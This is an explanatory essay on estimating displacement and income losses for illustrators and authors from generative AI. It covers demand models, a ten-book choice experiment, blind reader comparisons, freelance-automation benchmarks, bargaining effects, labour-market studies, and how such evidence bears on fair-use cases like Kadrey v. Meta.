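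appeal of product j to buyer i = (general appeal of j) + (i's response to price × price of j) + (i's taste for the feature × j's value on the feature) + random variation

Each buyer picks the most appealing option. Tastes for the feature differ between buyers, which the plain logit model doesn't allow.

Suppose editors choose between an illustrator's watercolour, an AI watercolour and a stock computer drawing. The watercolours have a feature value of 1 and the stock drawing has −1. Half of the editors have a taste of 1 for the feature and half have −1, and the options are otherwise equal. In this model, each watercolour gets 29% of the choices and the stock drawing gets the rest. If the illustrator became unavailable, a calculation from market shares would predict that 40% of the illustrator's clients switch to the AI picture. The model with varied tastes predicts 74%, because most of the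 illustrator's clients prefer watercolours.

### An experiment with ten books

Compiani and colleagues tested their method in June 2024 on people recruited online. Each participant saw ten bestsellers with covers, descriptions and reviews, and picked the one they would buy in a real bookshop. The researchers then removed that book and asked them to choose from the other nine. They randomized the order of the books and their prices, which ranged from $3 to $7, so neither depended on what participants liked. After exclusions, 9,265 participants remained.

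The researchers fitted their models only to the first choices, then used them to predict the second choices. Compared with the plain logit model, a model with ordinary attributes such as page count and year reduced the typical prediction error by about 12%. Features from cover images reduced it by 7%, features from descriptions by 17%, and features from reviews by 23%. The reviews presumably did best because readers mention things like plot twists and slow openings, which a cover can't show.

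Here is how often people switched to the most common second choice for three of the books, and what each model predicted:

| Book removed → most common second choice | Actual | Plain logit | Attributes | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dopamine Detox* → *Don't Believe Everything You Think* | 35.3% | 14.3% | 22.0% | 26.6% |
| *Please Tell Me* → *The Inmate* | 32.5% | 15.3% | 16.2% | 17.3% |
| *The Ashes & The Star-Cursed King* → *The Serpent & The Wings of Night* | 27.5% | 8.2% | 12.3% | 10.4% |

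The review model correctly ranked the five closest substitutes for *Dopamine Detox*. It also identified the right substitute for *Please Tell Me*, but predicted only about half as much switching as actually occurred. That level of accuracy would be good enough to find an illustrator's closest rivals, but too poor to count lost commissions reliably.

The failure in the last row is more worrying. The two fantasy novels belong to the same series, yet the review model predicted that readers would most often switch to a mystery. Compiani and colleagues attribute this to too little variation in the first choices. *The Ashes & The Star-Cursed King* seems to have been the least popular of the ten books, with about 5% of first choices, or more than 400 people. Most illustrators have far fewer clients than that and compete with thousands of others.

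Part of the problem is that embeddings are imperfect proxies for what buyers care about. Christensen and Compiani (2026), in *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals*, show that when the proxies are poor, the model gives them almost no weight and its predictions move towards those of the plain logit model. They use the model's errors in fitting the first choices to estimate and remove this bias. On the book data, the model identified the closest substitute for 40% of books without their correction and 70% with it. Without the correction, a study of illustrators would tend to understate switching to AI pictures in a similar style when those pictures have a small market share.

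The experiment also had no option to buy nothing, so it can't show how well the method predicts the outside option. This is a serious gap for magazines, which can always run an article without a picture. The choices were also hypothetical, although participants did respond to prices.

Compiani and colleagues then applied the method to purchases in 40 product categories on Amazon. On average, the predicted diversion to a product's closest substitute was 47%, compared with 22% in the plain logit model. They had no data on second choices to check these predictions against. They also found it hard to guess which kind of data would work best. Reviews were the most informative for shirts, and images worked well for Xbox games. A researcher studying illustrators should therefore probably collect the briefs and captions as well as the pictures.

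### Fonts and commissioned pictures

Fonts resemble illustrations more than bestsellers do, because fonts differ from one another mainly in how they look. In *Copyright and Competition*, a study of copyright protection, Han and Lee (2025) used image data to estimate substitution between fonts. The same approach could in principle show which AI pictures compete with a particular illustrator's work.

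But a designer can sell the same font thousands of times, while a magazine usually commissions a picture once. A demand model can't estimate the general appeal of a product with a single sale. The sensible solution is to treat the illustrator as the product and calculate the features from their portfolio. Even then, there would be little data. For the Amazon study, Compiani and colleagues kept only categories whose 15 most popular products had at least 2,000 combined purchases.

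A client can see only a portfolio before hiring an illustrator, but can see the finished AI picture before deciding to print it. Some clients will prefer this certainty. An embedding of the two pictures would not capture that advantage, or whether a person made the picture. The model therefore needs an extra yes-or-no feature for AI, with a taste for it that varies between clients, so that the data can show whether people who like an illustrator's watercolours will accept a generated one.

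Similarity measures can also mislead by missing substitutes that look different. An editor who used to commission watercolours may now fill the space with a photorealistic AI picture. That picture would be far from the watercolours in almost any embedding, even though it replaced them. A researcher who counted only the AI pictures that resemble an illustrator's work would miss this loss.

### Blind comparisons with expert writers

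Some researchers skip the demand model and ask people directly which work they prefer. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of at most 450 words. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all much weaker than the models of late 2026.

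In the first round, the models got the same instructions and sample passages as the human writers. For the second round, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts without knowing which was which. The AI excerpt won this often:

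| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | AI trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

The percentages in the left column are converted from odds ratios, which look more dramatic. Each odds ratio divides the AI excerpt's odds of winning by the human excerpt's odds, which squares the ratio of wins to losses. For style, the experts' judgments gave the trained model an odds ratio of 8.16, so it won about 2.9 times as often as it lost, not eight times.

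The reversal among the experts is still striking and seems to hold for most authors. The trained models won more than half of the comparisons on writing quality for 28 of the 30 authors. The result was narrower in a much larger blind quiz by The New York Times, which Chakrabarty and colleagues mention, where 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

However, nobody in the experiment chose between an AI passage and the author's own work. When readers judged writing quality, they saw imitations of Rushdie by the AI and by a creative-writing student. When they judged style, they also saw a real passage, but only as a reference. The experiment is therefore better evidence about competition between AI and people hired to write in another author's style, such as ghostwriters, than about whether Rushdie will sell fewer novels. Someone who buys a Rushdie novel may want his name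 on the cover and a story that holds together for 400 pages, and a 450-word excerpt can't test the effect of either.

General readers also hardly agreed with each other about which excerpts were better written, so a 70% average is consistent with large differences in taste. Those differences matter a great deal for diversion, because the 30% who preferred the human excerpt may include most of the people who buy literary fiction, or hardly any of them.

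### Labels and prices

Outside an experiment, buyers usually see a price and sometimes know whether AI made the work. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that their results may not hold once readers know AI wrote the text, but they argue that readers may choose AI anyway if it is cheap enough. Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, compared with about $25,000 for a human writer in the study. The $81 doesn't include the cost of turning the raw text into a publishable book.

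A researcher can measure how much buyers care about the label by showing the same picture to two randomly chosen groups, telling one that a person made it and the other that AI did, and asking for the most they would pay. To discourage careless answers, the researcher can draw a price at random and make people buy at that price if it is no higher than the amount they stated. (Deceiving one group about the label would be awkward when the sales are real, so pairs of very similar pictures would be better.)

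To calculate diversion, the study has to report how many clients would pay a premium for human work above the actual price gap, because the average difference between the groups would not be enough. Suppose commissions cost £200, AI pictures cost £4, and 100 clients would pay an average of £60 extra for human work. If every client would pay £60 extra, nobody will pay the £196 difference. If 80 would pay £25 extra and 20 would pay £200 extra, the average is still £60, but 20 clients will keep commissioning.

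In a hypothetical case, a generator imitates an illustrator's style so well that the embeddings of their pictures are nearly identical. In a blind test, 40 of the illustrator's 100 past clients prefer the AI picture. Once they see the prices, 70 choose it. If the AI option then disappears, 25 of those 70 commission the illustrator, and the others use stock photos or print no picture. The displacement rate for this illustrator is 25 ÷ 70, or about 36%. We could not have calculated this rate from the similarity of the pictures or the blind test result.

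### Whether a client would accept the work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 freelance projects, collected mostly from freelancers on Upwork, each with the original brief and the finished work. The projects include product design, animation and architecture, and their median price was $200. Human evaluators compare an AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's work as at least equally good.

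When the index came out in October 2025, the best system passed on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% in November. If all 240 projects counted, the best result rose from 6 projects to 99 in about a year. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, puts the next-best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, at about 21% each, and warns against reading the index as a rate of job losses.

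The freelance studies of ChatGPT's first year therefore measured substitution towards systems that would have failed nearly all of these projects. But a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI will take 41.3% of such jobs, because the index leaves out work that requires talking to the client, which is a large part of many commissions. Brand and Burnham (2026) make a similar point in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* about this and other tests, whose tasks are more self-contained than those of a real profession.

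The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* could also understate substitution. An editor who can get a picture for £4 may accept one that is worse than a £200 commission, even if the evaluators would fail it. The average pass rate also covers very different kinds of work. Scale AI's RLI page lists logos and advertising images among the early successes, so the pass rate for a simple spot illustration may be well above the average.

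One project asked for a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had used an image generator to make it, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. The result might have satisfied a client who only wanted a picture, but not one who wanted to build the bathroom. An automated judge seems prone to overlook such flaws. It passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while human evaluators passed it on about 6%.

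AI can cost a significant amount on projects this large. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each one. Suppose an attempt costs $40 on average. At a 15.8% pass rate, a client who tried AI on every project would pay 40 ÷ 0.158 = $253 for each acceptable result, more than the median freelancer's price. At 41.3%, the cost falls to $97. Neither figure includes the client's time spent checking the work. Better models can therefore increase substitution a lot even when the cost of an attempt stays the same.

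GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, uses narrower tasks that are common to many professions, such as writing and administrative work. Mazeika and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI was already close to human professionals on these tasks. In June 2026, Fable 5 had the highest score, 1,932 points, on a version run by Artificial Analysis (2026). The scores are relative to other models, so they can't be converted into the share of clients who would choose AI over a person.

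### A study for one illustrator

A study of one illustrator could combine the second choices of the book experiment with real money. Suppose an illustrator has 40 past clients, including some who no longer commission anything, and each brings five articles that it is about to publish. For each article, the art director first makes an AI picture in the usual way, then chooses from a list:

| Option | Price |
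|---|---|
| Commission this illustrator | £200 |
| Commission another illustrator the client knows | £180 |
| License a stock photo | £10 |
| Print the AI picture | £4 |
| Print no picture | £0 |

The researcher then removes the AI picture from the list and asks again. To make both answers count, the researcher randomly picks one of the client's articles and one of the two answers given for it, and the client has to print that choice and pay for it from its own budget. If the researcher paid, clients would probably commission more than they normally do.

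Half of the clients should see the list without AI first, because an art director who has just chosen a £4 picture may find £200 more expensive than they otherwise would. Comparing the two halves would show whether the order has this effect. The researcher could also vary the illustrator's fee at random between, say, £160 and £240, if the illustrator agrees to work for those amounts. That would show how much of the switching depends on price.

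Suppose clients choose AI for 80 of the 200 articles. If AI were unavailable, they would give 16 of the 80 to this illustrator and 10 to other illustrators, use stock photos for 38, and run 16 without a picture. The displacement rate is 16 ÷ 80 = 20% for this illustrator and 26 ÷ 80 ≈ 33% for illustrators as a whole. Applying the 33% to this illustrator would also count work that other illustrators lost.

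For a displacement rate p and n articles with AI as the first choice, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.2 and n = 80, the margin of error is 9 percentage points. But articles from the same client are not independent, because an art director who likes the illustrator will probably choose them more than once. If each client chose AI for two articles and the correlation between its answers is 0.5, the 80 articles provide only as much information as 80 ÷ 1.5 = 53 independent ones. The margin grows to 11 points, so the rate could be from about 9% to 31%.

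Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 articles with AI as the first choice, or 185 clients, and few illustrators have that many clients. If the 40 clients are all the illustrator has ever had, the margin is somewhat smaller than 11 points, because only the choice of articles is random.

The illustrator's invoices can narrow the range further. Suppose the 40 clients print 300 AI pictures a year. The study implies 60 lost commissions, with a range of 28 to 92. If the same clients commissioned 70 pictures a year before they used AI and commission 20 now, the loss is unlikely to be much above 50, which makes the top of the range implausible unless they have started publishing more articles.

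To get more precise estimates, the researcher could run the same study with 100 illustrators and fit one demand model to all 4,000 clients, using features from the portfolios. The model would estimate each illustrator's losses partly from what happened to others with similar work. Before relying on it, the researcher should fit it without the second choices of some illustrators' clients and check whether it predicts them, since in the book experiment this kind of model did worst on an unpopular book.

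A study of past clients leaves out people who would have discovered the illustrator this year but generated a picture instead. They may account for a small part of an established illustrator's loss, but could account for nearly all of a recent graduate's. To study a new illustrator's loss, researchers would have to recruit magazines that commission similar work and include the newcomer's portfolio among the options, although art directors would then give it more attention than they normally would.

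## From lost jobs to lost income

An illustrator who loses 60 commissions at £200 each has not necessarily lost £12,000. Part of each fee would have gone on materials, and the illustrator may find other work for the spare hours. The loss could also be more than £12,000 if the remaining clients now pay less. For one year,

income lost = (jobs lost × margin on each) + (jobs kept × cut in fee) − earnings from freed time − gain from using AI

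The number of jobs lost is the number of AI outputs multiplied by the displacement rate. The margin is the fee minus cash costs. The imaginary guild's cost of £80 per picture included the illustrator's time, but this calculation leaves time out of the costs because the third term already accounts for it. Counting it twice would understate the loss. For stock pictures, the margin is far below the price because the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied pays image authors only 33% of the net price.

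### One illustrator, two displacement rates

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an illustrator would sell 120 commissions a year at £200 if image generators didn't exist. Each commission takes six hours and £20 of materials, so illustration pays £30 an hour. Clients now print 300 AI pictures a year, and the fee has fallen to £180. The illustrator spends some of the freed hours teaching and the rest looking for work, earning an average of £10 an hour across them. AI tools save £10 on each remaining commission.

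| | Displacement rate 10% | Displacement rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Commissions lost | 30 | 90 |
| Margin on lost commissions | £5,400 | £16,200 |
| Fee cut on remaining commissions | + £1,800 | + £600 |
| Earnings from freed time | − £1,800 | − £5,400 |
| Gain from using AI | − £900 | − £300 |
| Income lost | £4,500 | £11,100 |
| Share of income without AI | 21% | 51% |

Changing one of the other inputs at a time gives these ranges for the loss:

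| Input | Displacement rate 10% | Displacement rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Fee cut of £0 to £60 | £2,700 to £8,100 | £10,500 to £12,300 |
| Freed hour earns £25 to £0 | £1,800 to £6,300 | £3,000 to £16,500 |
| AI saves £40 to £0 per commission | £1,800 to £5,400 | £10,200 to £11,400 |

Raising the displacement rate from 10% to 30% adds £6,600 to the loss, more than varying any other input does at the low rate. At the high rate, varying the value of a freed hour changes the loss by about twice that amount. The ranges are arbitrary, but the pattern follows from the formula, which multiplies the fee cut by the commissions kept and the value of freed time by the commissions lost. Researchers surveying illustrators who have lost most of their work should therefore ask them what they now earn in the hours they used to spend drawing.

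Those hours may be worth little if many people with similar skills are looking for work at once. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since language models arrived, job-finding and job-switching rates in the United States had fallen more for workers highly exposed to AI than for others.

The £20 fee cut is plausible but poorly supported. On the Chinese commission platform that Zhang and colleagues studied, prices for commercial anime pictures fell by about 9% relative to wallpapers after the NovelAI leak. However, these prices are the lower end of clients' posted budgets, which may differ from what the clients actually paid.

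### Lower fees when nobody switches

A client's threat to switch to AI can reduce a fee even if the client never switches. Suppose a magazine would pay up to £320 for a picture. The illustrator would accept as little as £80, which covers £20 of materials and the £60 the illustrator could earn elsewhere in the six hours the picture takes. If they split the difference, the fee is £200.

The magazine can now gain £100 by using an AI picture, which costs £4 and is worth £104 to it. It will pay the illustrator at most £220, because a higher fee would leave it worse off than using AI. The new midpoint is £150. If all 120 commissions are priced this way and nothing else changes, the illustrator loses £6,000 a year. That is more than the loss at a 10% displacement rate, even though the displacement rate here is zero because no client has printed an AI picture.

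Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, compared American employees' wages with an index of how easily their jobs could be automated, and concluded that the threat of automation lowers wages even where employers don't adopt the technology. The evidence predates generative AI, and jobs that are easy to automate may also be easy to move abroad, which would hold down wages too.

In more recent payroll data, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found little sign of lower base pay. American employers had adjusted to AI mainly by changing how many people they employed. Freelancers may be more vulnerable to fee cuts because they negotiate a new price for each job. A researcher could look for this effect by comparing what clients who use no AI pay for pictures a generator could make with what they pay for pictures it couldn't.

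### Beginners, leavers and new kinds of work

A count of lost sales also omits people who never get a first job. Using ADP payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in less exposed occupations. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

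The researchers don't claim that AI caused all of the divergence. Some of it began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so higher borrowing costs are a less convincing explanation.

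Beginners who lose commissions can also lose practice that would have raised their later earnings. Suppose a new illustrator would have drawn 20 pictures at £50 each, and the practice would have raised their later earnings by £500 a year for ten years. The illustrator loses £1,000 in fees and up to £5,000 in later earnings. If many beginners miss out, magazines in 2036 will have fewer experienced illustrators to choose from, and those who remain may charge more, which would pass part of the loss on to future clients.

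Illustrators who quit create the opposite gap in the data. Suppose 100 illustrators each earn £20,000 a year from illustration, then AI drives 20 of them out and the other 80 earn £19,000. A survey of working illustrators would find a 5% fall in average income, although total income from illustration has fallen by 24%. Makridis's *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* finds that American artists' earnings barely changed. That finding could have this weakness, because an artist who becomes a teacher no longer counts towards artists' average pay. Tax records that follow the same people from job to job would avoid the problem, and would also show what they earn in the time they no longer spend illustrating.

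AI also creates work, but often for people other than those whose work it replaces. If a magazine replaces an illustrator with AI and hires someone to animate the pictures, the animator's fee belongs in a total for all creative workers but doesn't reduce the illustrator's loss.

### How employees can keep their jobs

An employee can lose tasks to AI without losing the job. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, treat a job as a bundle of tasks and separate three effects of AI on it:

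employment growth in a job ≈ −a × (mean exposure) + b × (concentration of exposure) + c × (firm's use of AI)

A task's exposure is how much AI improves at doing it. Mean exposure averages this over a job's tasks, giving important tasks more weight, and captures the direct substitution of AI for labour. In the model, higher mean exposure reduces employment if firms can replace labour with AI within a task more easily than they can replace one occupation's work with another's.

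Concentration is the weighted average of the squared distance between each task's exposure and the mean exposure. Suppose a staff designer has two equally important tasks, drawing covers and dealing with printers. If AI improves by 0.5 at both, mean exposure is 0.5 and concentration is zero. If it improves by 1 at covers and not at all at dealing with printers, the mean is still 0.5 but concentration is 0.25. In the second case, the designer can spend more time dealing with printers, so the job is safer. The third effect is that AI can help the whole firm grow and hire.

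To estimate these effects, Hampole and colleagues used American résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023. They identified employees who built AI applications, used a language model to extract what each application did, and matched the applications to the tasks of other occupations. Growing firms might adopt AI for the same reasons they hire, so the researchers also used data on which universities each firm recruited from between 2005 and 2009. Firms that already hired from universities that later produced many AI specialists could adopt AI more cheaply, presumably for reasons unrelated to the firms' prospects.

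Within a firm, a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's mean exposure reduced its share of employment by about 14.5% over five years, while the same increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5%. When the researchers also compared different firms, a similar increase in a firm's AI use raised employment in an occupation by almost 20%.

These effects largely cancelled out. The best-paid jobs were among the most exposed, but their share of employment rose by about 3% relative to the average. Business and financial jobs lost 2.2%. Food preparation and serving jobs lost 4.6%, even though AI could do few of their tasks, because their employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly than firms that did.

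These estimates are only relative, so they would be the same if AI had reduced employment in every job by 5%. Some of the growth may have come at other firms' expense. In a model by the economist Mileni Munari, firms that automate take customers from competitors, which hurts the competitors' workers. The data cover publicly traded companies and mostly older kinds of AI, such as software that predicts fraud.

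Freelancers probably benefit less from the offsetting effects. An illustrator can move to other tasks, and the income formula includes that pay as earnings from freed time. But a magazine that grows because of AI may hire more staff without commissioning more pictures. Small net losses among employees are therefore weak evidence that freelancers' losses are small.

### What buyers gain

When a client still commissions a picture at a lower fee, the client gains exactly what the illustrator loses, but the two amounts can differ when the client switches to AI. In the example, leaving aside the fee cut and the savings from AI tools, the illustrator loses £120 for each lost commission, which is the £180 margin minus the £60 gained from the freed time.

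The client gained more than the £120 the illustrator lost if the client would still have chosen AI when offered the picture for £80, the illustrator's lowest acceptable fee. A client who would have accepted that offer gained less than £120, so the two are worse off in total than before the switch. AI pictures that replaced no paid work add to buyers' gains without taking a sale from anyone.

The available estimates of buyers' gains are much broader. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up AI chatbots for a month for a randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500. The average value was $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year for 115 million users. The median was about $11, so a minority of users get most of the gain. The choices were hypothetical, and the estimate leaves out effects on other people,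 such as a loss of expertise.

Comparing the $172 billion with illustrators' losses would be misleading, because the figure includes everything people do with chatbots, from finding information to writing code. Other things equal, people who used AI for writing or multimedia did not value it significantly more than people who didn't. The gain from AI pictures may be a small part of the total.

Books offer a closer comparison. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that monthly ebook releases on Amazon roughly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text. Using a nested logit model, they estimated that AI books raised readers' benefit, net of what they paid, by about 7% in 2025. A retitled revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the gain only as modest.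 Authors who were active before language models released more books afterwards, so AI does not seem to have stopped them writing, though they could still have earned less.

Large amounts of AI work can also make good work harder to find. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models a search cost that rises with the amount of AI content and affects every buyer, including those who want human work. If this cost is low, more AI content always raises total welfare. If it is high, welfare first rises and then falls. The researchers tuned their simulation so that only some human creators would survive, which means it shows what could happen rather than what is likely.

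### A transfer or a harm

On one view, the illustrator's loss is a transfer that comes with progress. Clients keep money they used to pay in fees, and some get pictures they could never have afforded. Photographers similarly took work from engravers. If every seller who lost customers to a cheaper rival could claim compensation, new products would cost more and people would have less reason to leave shrinking trades. Antitrust law doesn't treat such losses as violations. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Goldberg said of less competitive stock-image sellers being squeezed out, "Is that a bad thing? I'm not sure."

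The other position is that the loss is a harm worth measuring even if others gain. Clients may gain enough to compensate illustrators in full, but that doesn't help the illustrators if nobody pays them. In the example, the £4,500 loss is a fifth of one person's income, while a magazine may hardly notice the savings. Equitable Growth (2026) warns that workers might not share in AI's gains without deliberate policy. Goldberg and Lam say their findings may support some compensation for people whose work trained the models, but they don't fully compare the gains and losses.

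*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a reason the loss may be more than a transfer. A firm that replaces workers keeps the savings, but other firms bear most of the cost when those workers spend less. Firms may therefore automate more than is good for them as a group. Falling wages don't solve this, because workers who keep their jobs at lower pay also spend less. The argument is much stronger for layoffs across a whole economy than for illustrators, whose spending is a tiny share of the total. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no evidence of widespread job losses up to June 2026.

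To show that AI benefits society overall, people who call the loss a transfer need an estimate of buyers' gains that accounts for worse pictures and longer searches. They also need to know whether illustrators find other uses for their time and how much training beginners miss, but not how much any particular illustrator lost. A high displacement rate would not refute their position, but the position would be hard to defend if illustrators found little use for most of the freed hours and clients gained little from switching.

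Compensating a particular illustrator requires every term in the income formula, an estimate of how many years the loss will last, and evidence that AI caused it rather than budget cuts. Insurance could require less information. A policy might pay every insured illustrator whenever average commission income in the trade fell by 20%, whatever the cause. Nobody would have to estimate a displacement rate, but an illustrator who lost all their income in a good year for the trade would get nothing. A government planning grants or retraining needs totals for whole groups, so errors about individuals matter less if they average out. But it must also count beginners who never got a commission and illustrators who have already left.

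## Use of the tools in copyright cases about AI

An illustrator who wants compensation from an AI company in the United States will probably have to sue for copyright infringement, claiming that the company copied pictures to train its model. AI companies usually answer that the copying was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Whether the defence succeeds depends partly on how many sales the copyright owner loses because of the copying, so judges have started to ask for the kind of evidence that merger investigators use.

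### What fair use asks

Under the US Copyright Act, judges deciding whether copying is fair use must consider four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on "the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work". Judges weigh all four together, and the defendant has to prove fair use.

Under the fourth factor, courts count only harm from substitution. If a savage parody puts readers off a novel, courts disregard the lost sales because nobody bought the parody in place of the novel. They do count sales lost when readers download a free copy instead of buying the book. Judges also have to consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. This matters for AI because a single company's model may take few sales while all the models together take many.

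The fourth fair use factor concerns harm to the market for the copied work. If a magazine generates a picture instead of licensing an illustrator's old one, the illustrator loses a sale of a picture that the AI company may have copied. But if the magazine would otherwise have commissioned a new picture, that picture never existed and can't have been copied. A judge might still give lost commissions some weight, since copyright protects old works in order to encourage new ones, but a displacement rate for commissions doesn't directly measure harm to the market for copied works. An illustrator whose pictures were never copied has no claim, however many commissions they have lost to AI.

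### Sprigman's proposal

Sprigman starts from a case about magazine illustration. In 1984 Vanity Fair paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let an artist use her portrait of the musician Prince as a reference. The artist, Andy Warhol, made sixteen works from it. When Prince died in 2016, Vanity Fair's parent company paid the Warhol Foundation $10,000 to put another of these works on a magazine cover, and Goldsmith got nothing. The Supreme Court ruled in Goldsmith's favour in 2023. Its decision was about the purpose of the copying, but even on that question it relied on substitution, reasoning that both pictures served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince.

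Sprigman thinks the court was guessing. Some editors might want a sober black-and-white photograph and others a bright orange print, and few might accept one in place of the other. To find out, Sprigman would apply the hypothetical monopolist test or the Brown Shoe criteria, with three changes for copyright, using past prices or interviews with art directors.

Sprigman would first change the size of the price rise, using more than 5% for works that cost more to create, because competition from copies threatens the owner's ability to recover that cost. The essay gives no formula, but a simple one would divide the cost of creation by the expected revenue. If a photograph costs £600 to make and the photographer expects to sell 20 licences at £100, the cost is 30% of revenue, so an economist would ask how many editors would switch if the licence cost £130. A larger rise makes more works count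 as competitors, which helps copyright owners. It may not help much against AI, because generated pictures are already much cheaper.

Sprigman would also compare the defendant's work with lawful substitutes. Goldsmith's copyright doesn't stop anyone else from photographing Prince. If 100 editors gave up Goldsmith's photograph, and 10 chose the Warhol while 90 chose other photographers' portraits, the Warhol would have little effect on what Goldsmith could charge. Sprigman is comparing diversion ratios, although he doesn't use the term.

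The last change is to filter out similarity that copyright doesn't protect. An editor may accept the Warhol simply because it shows Prince's face, which Goldsmith doesn't own. Nobody owns a general artistic style either. Sprigman suggests asking buyers why they see two works as interchangeable, and giving the substitution less weight if their reasons have nothing to do with the protected parts.

Sprigman admits that people's answers to hypothetical questions can be unreliable, and that the method can lead to the wrong legal result. Suppose someone translates an English novel into Zulu without permission, and the publisher never planned a Zulu edition. Hardly any English readers would switch to it, so the diversion ratio is low and the translation takes no sales. A court would still almost certainly reject a fair use defence, because the Copyright Act gives authors control over translations.

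The proposal was designed for disputes in which one work copies another. An AI company copies millions of works to build a model, and most of the model's outputs don't copy any of them closely. A judge has to decide whether competition from those outputs counts, and what the market would have looked like if the company hadn't copied the works.

### Three theories of harm in *Kadrey v. Meta*

Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and using them to train its Llama language models. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, while saying that training on copyrighted works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases. The opinion considers three ways in which training could harm the market for a book:

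| Theory of harm | Chhabria's conclusion |
|---|---|
| The model reproduces the book, so people read it there | Failed, because neither side's expert could get more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of Llama |
| The author loses the fee for a training licence | Failed, because this loss doesn't count |
| The model helps people produce a flood of competing books | Potentially a winning argument, but the authors offered almost no evidence |

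The objection to counting lost licence fees is that the argument is circular. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee, so if the fee counted, every owner could show harm. In a brief filed in a later case, however, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that a real market for training licences now exists and that courts should count the loss of that market.

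The third theory is market dilution. A reader can substitute an AI-generated romance novel for a human-written one even if the two have no sentence in common. In most copyright cases such substitution hardly matters, because one loosely similar book takes few sales from another. Chhabria thought AI was different because a model can produce millions of competing works with very little human time or creativity.

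Chhabria expected the harm to be uneven. Gardening guides and news articles seemed vulnerable to him because readers mainly want the information. Agatha Christie's sales seemed safe, but an unknown crime writer might never get noticed. Suppose a genre sells a million books a year, half of them by famous authors, and generated books take 100,000 of those sales. If the famous authors lose nothing, the others lose 20% of their sales, twice the genre's average loss of 10%. Most of the plaintiffs were famous, so they would have had difficulty showing dilution even if it was happening.

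They also hardly tried. They didn't mention dilution in their complaint or their own motion, and Chhabria listed four questions that their evidence left open. Each could be studied with methods that economists already use:

| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Can Llama produce such books, or will it soon? | Blind comparisons of its output with human writing |
| Which books do they compete with? | Readers' second choices, or a demand model based on descriptions and reviews |
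| How many sales do those books lose? | Sales of generated books multiplied by their displacement rate |
| How much of the loss comes from training on copyrighted books? | A comparison with a model trained without them |

Reimers and Waldfogel's ebook data show a large influx of generated books, but counting them would not be enough to show market harm, because a book that nobody buys doesn't take sales from other books.

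### A world without copyrighted training data

The last question is the hardest. Chhabria wrote that the right comparison is with a world in which companies hadn't trained language models on copyrighted books, rather than one without language models. Some of the harm would have happened anyway, because a model trained on old novels and other material out of copyright could also write romances, though probably worse ones. So

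sales lost to copying = (sales if models had no copyrighted training) − (actual sales)

Suppose a romance novelist now sells 8,000 books a year, but would sell 10,000 without AI and 8,500 if companies had trained their models only on material out of copyright. AI has reduced the novelist's annual sales by 2,000, but only 500 of those lost sales are due to the copying of copyrighted material. The studies of freelancers, stock images and Pixiv estimate how a market changed when AI arrived, so their results correspond to the 2,000. An author who presented such a result in court would still have to show how much of it was due to the copying.

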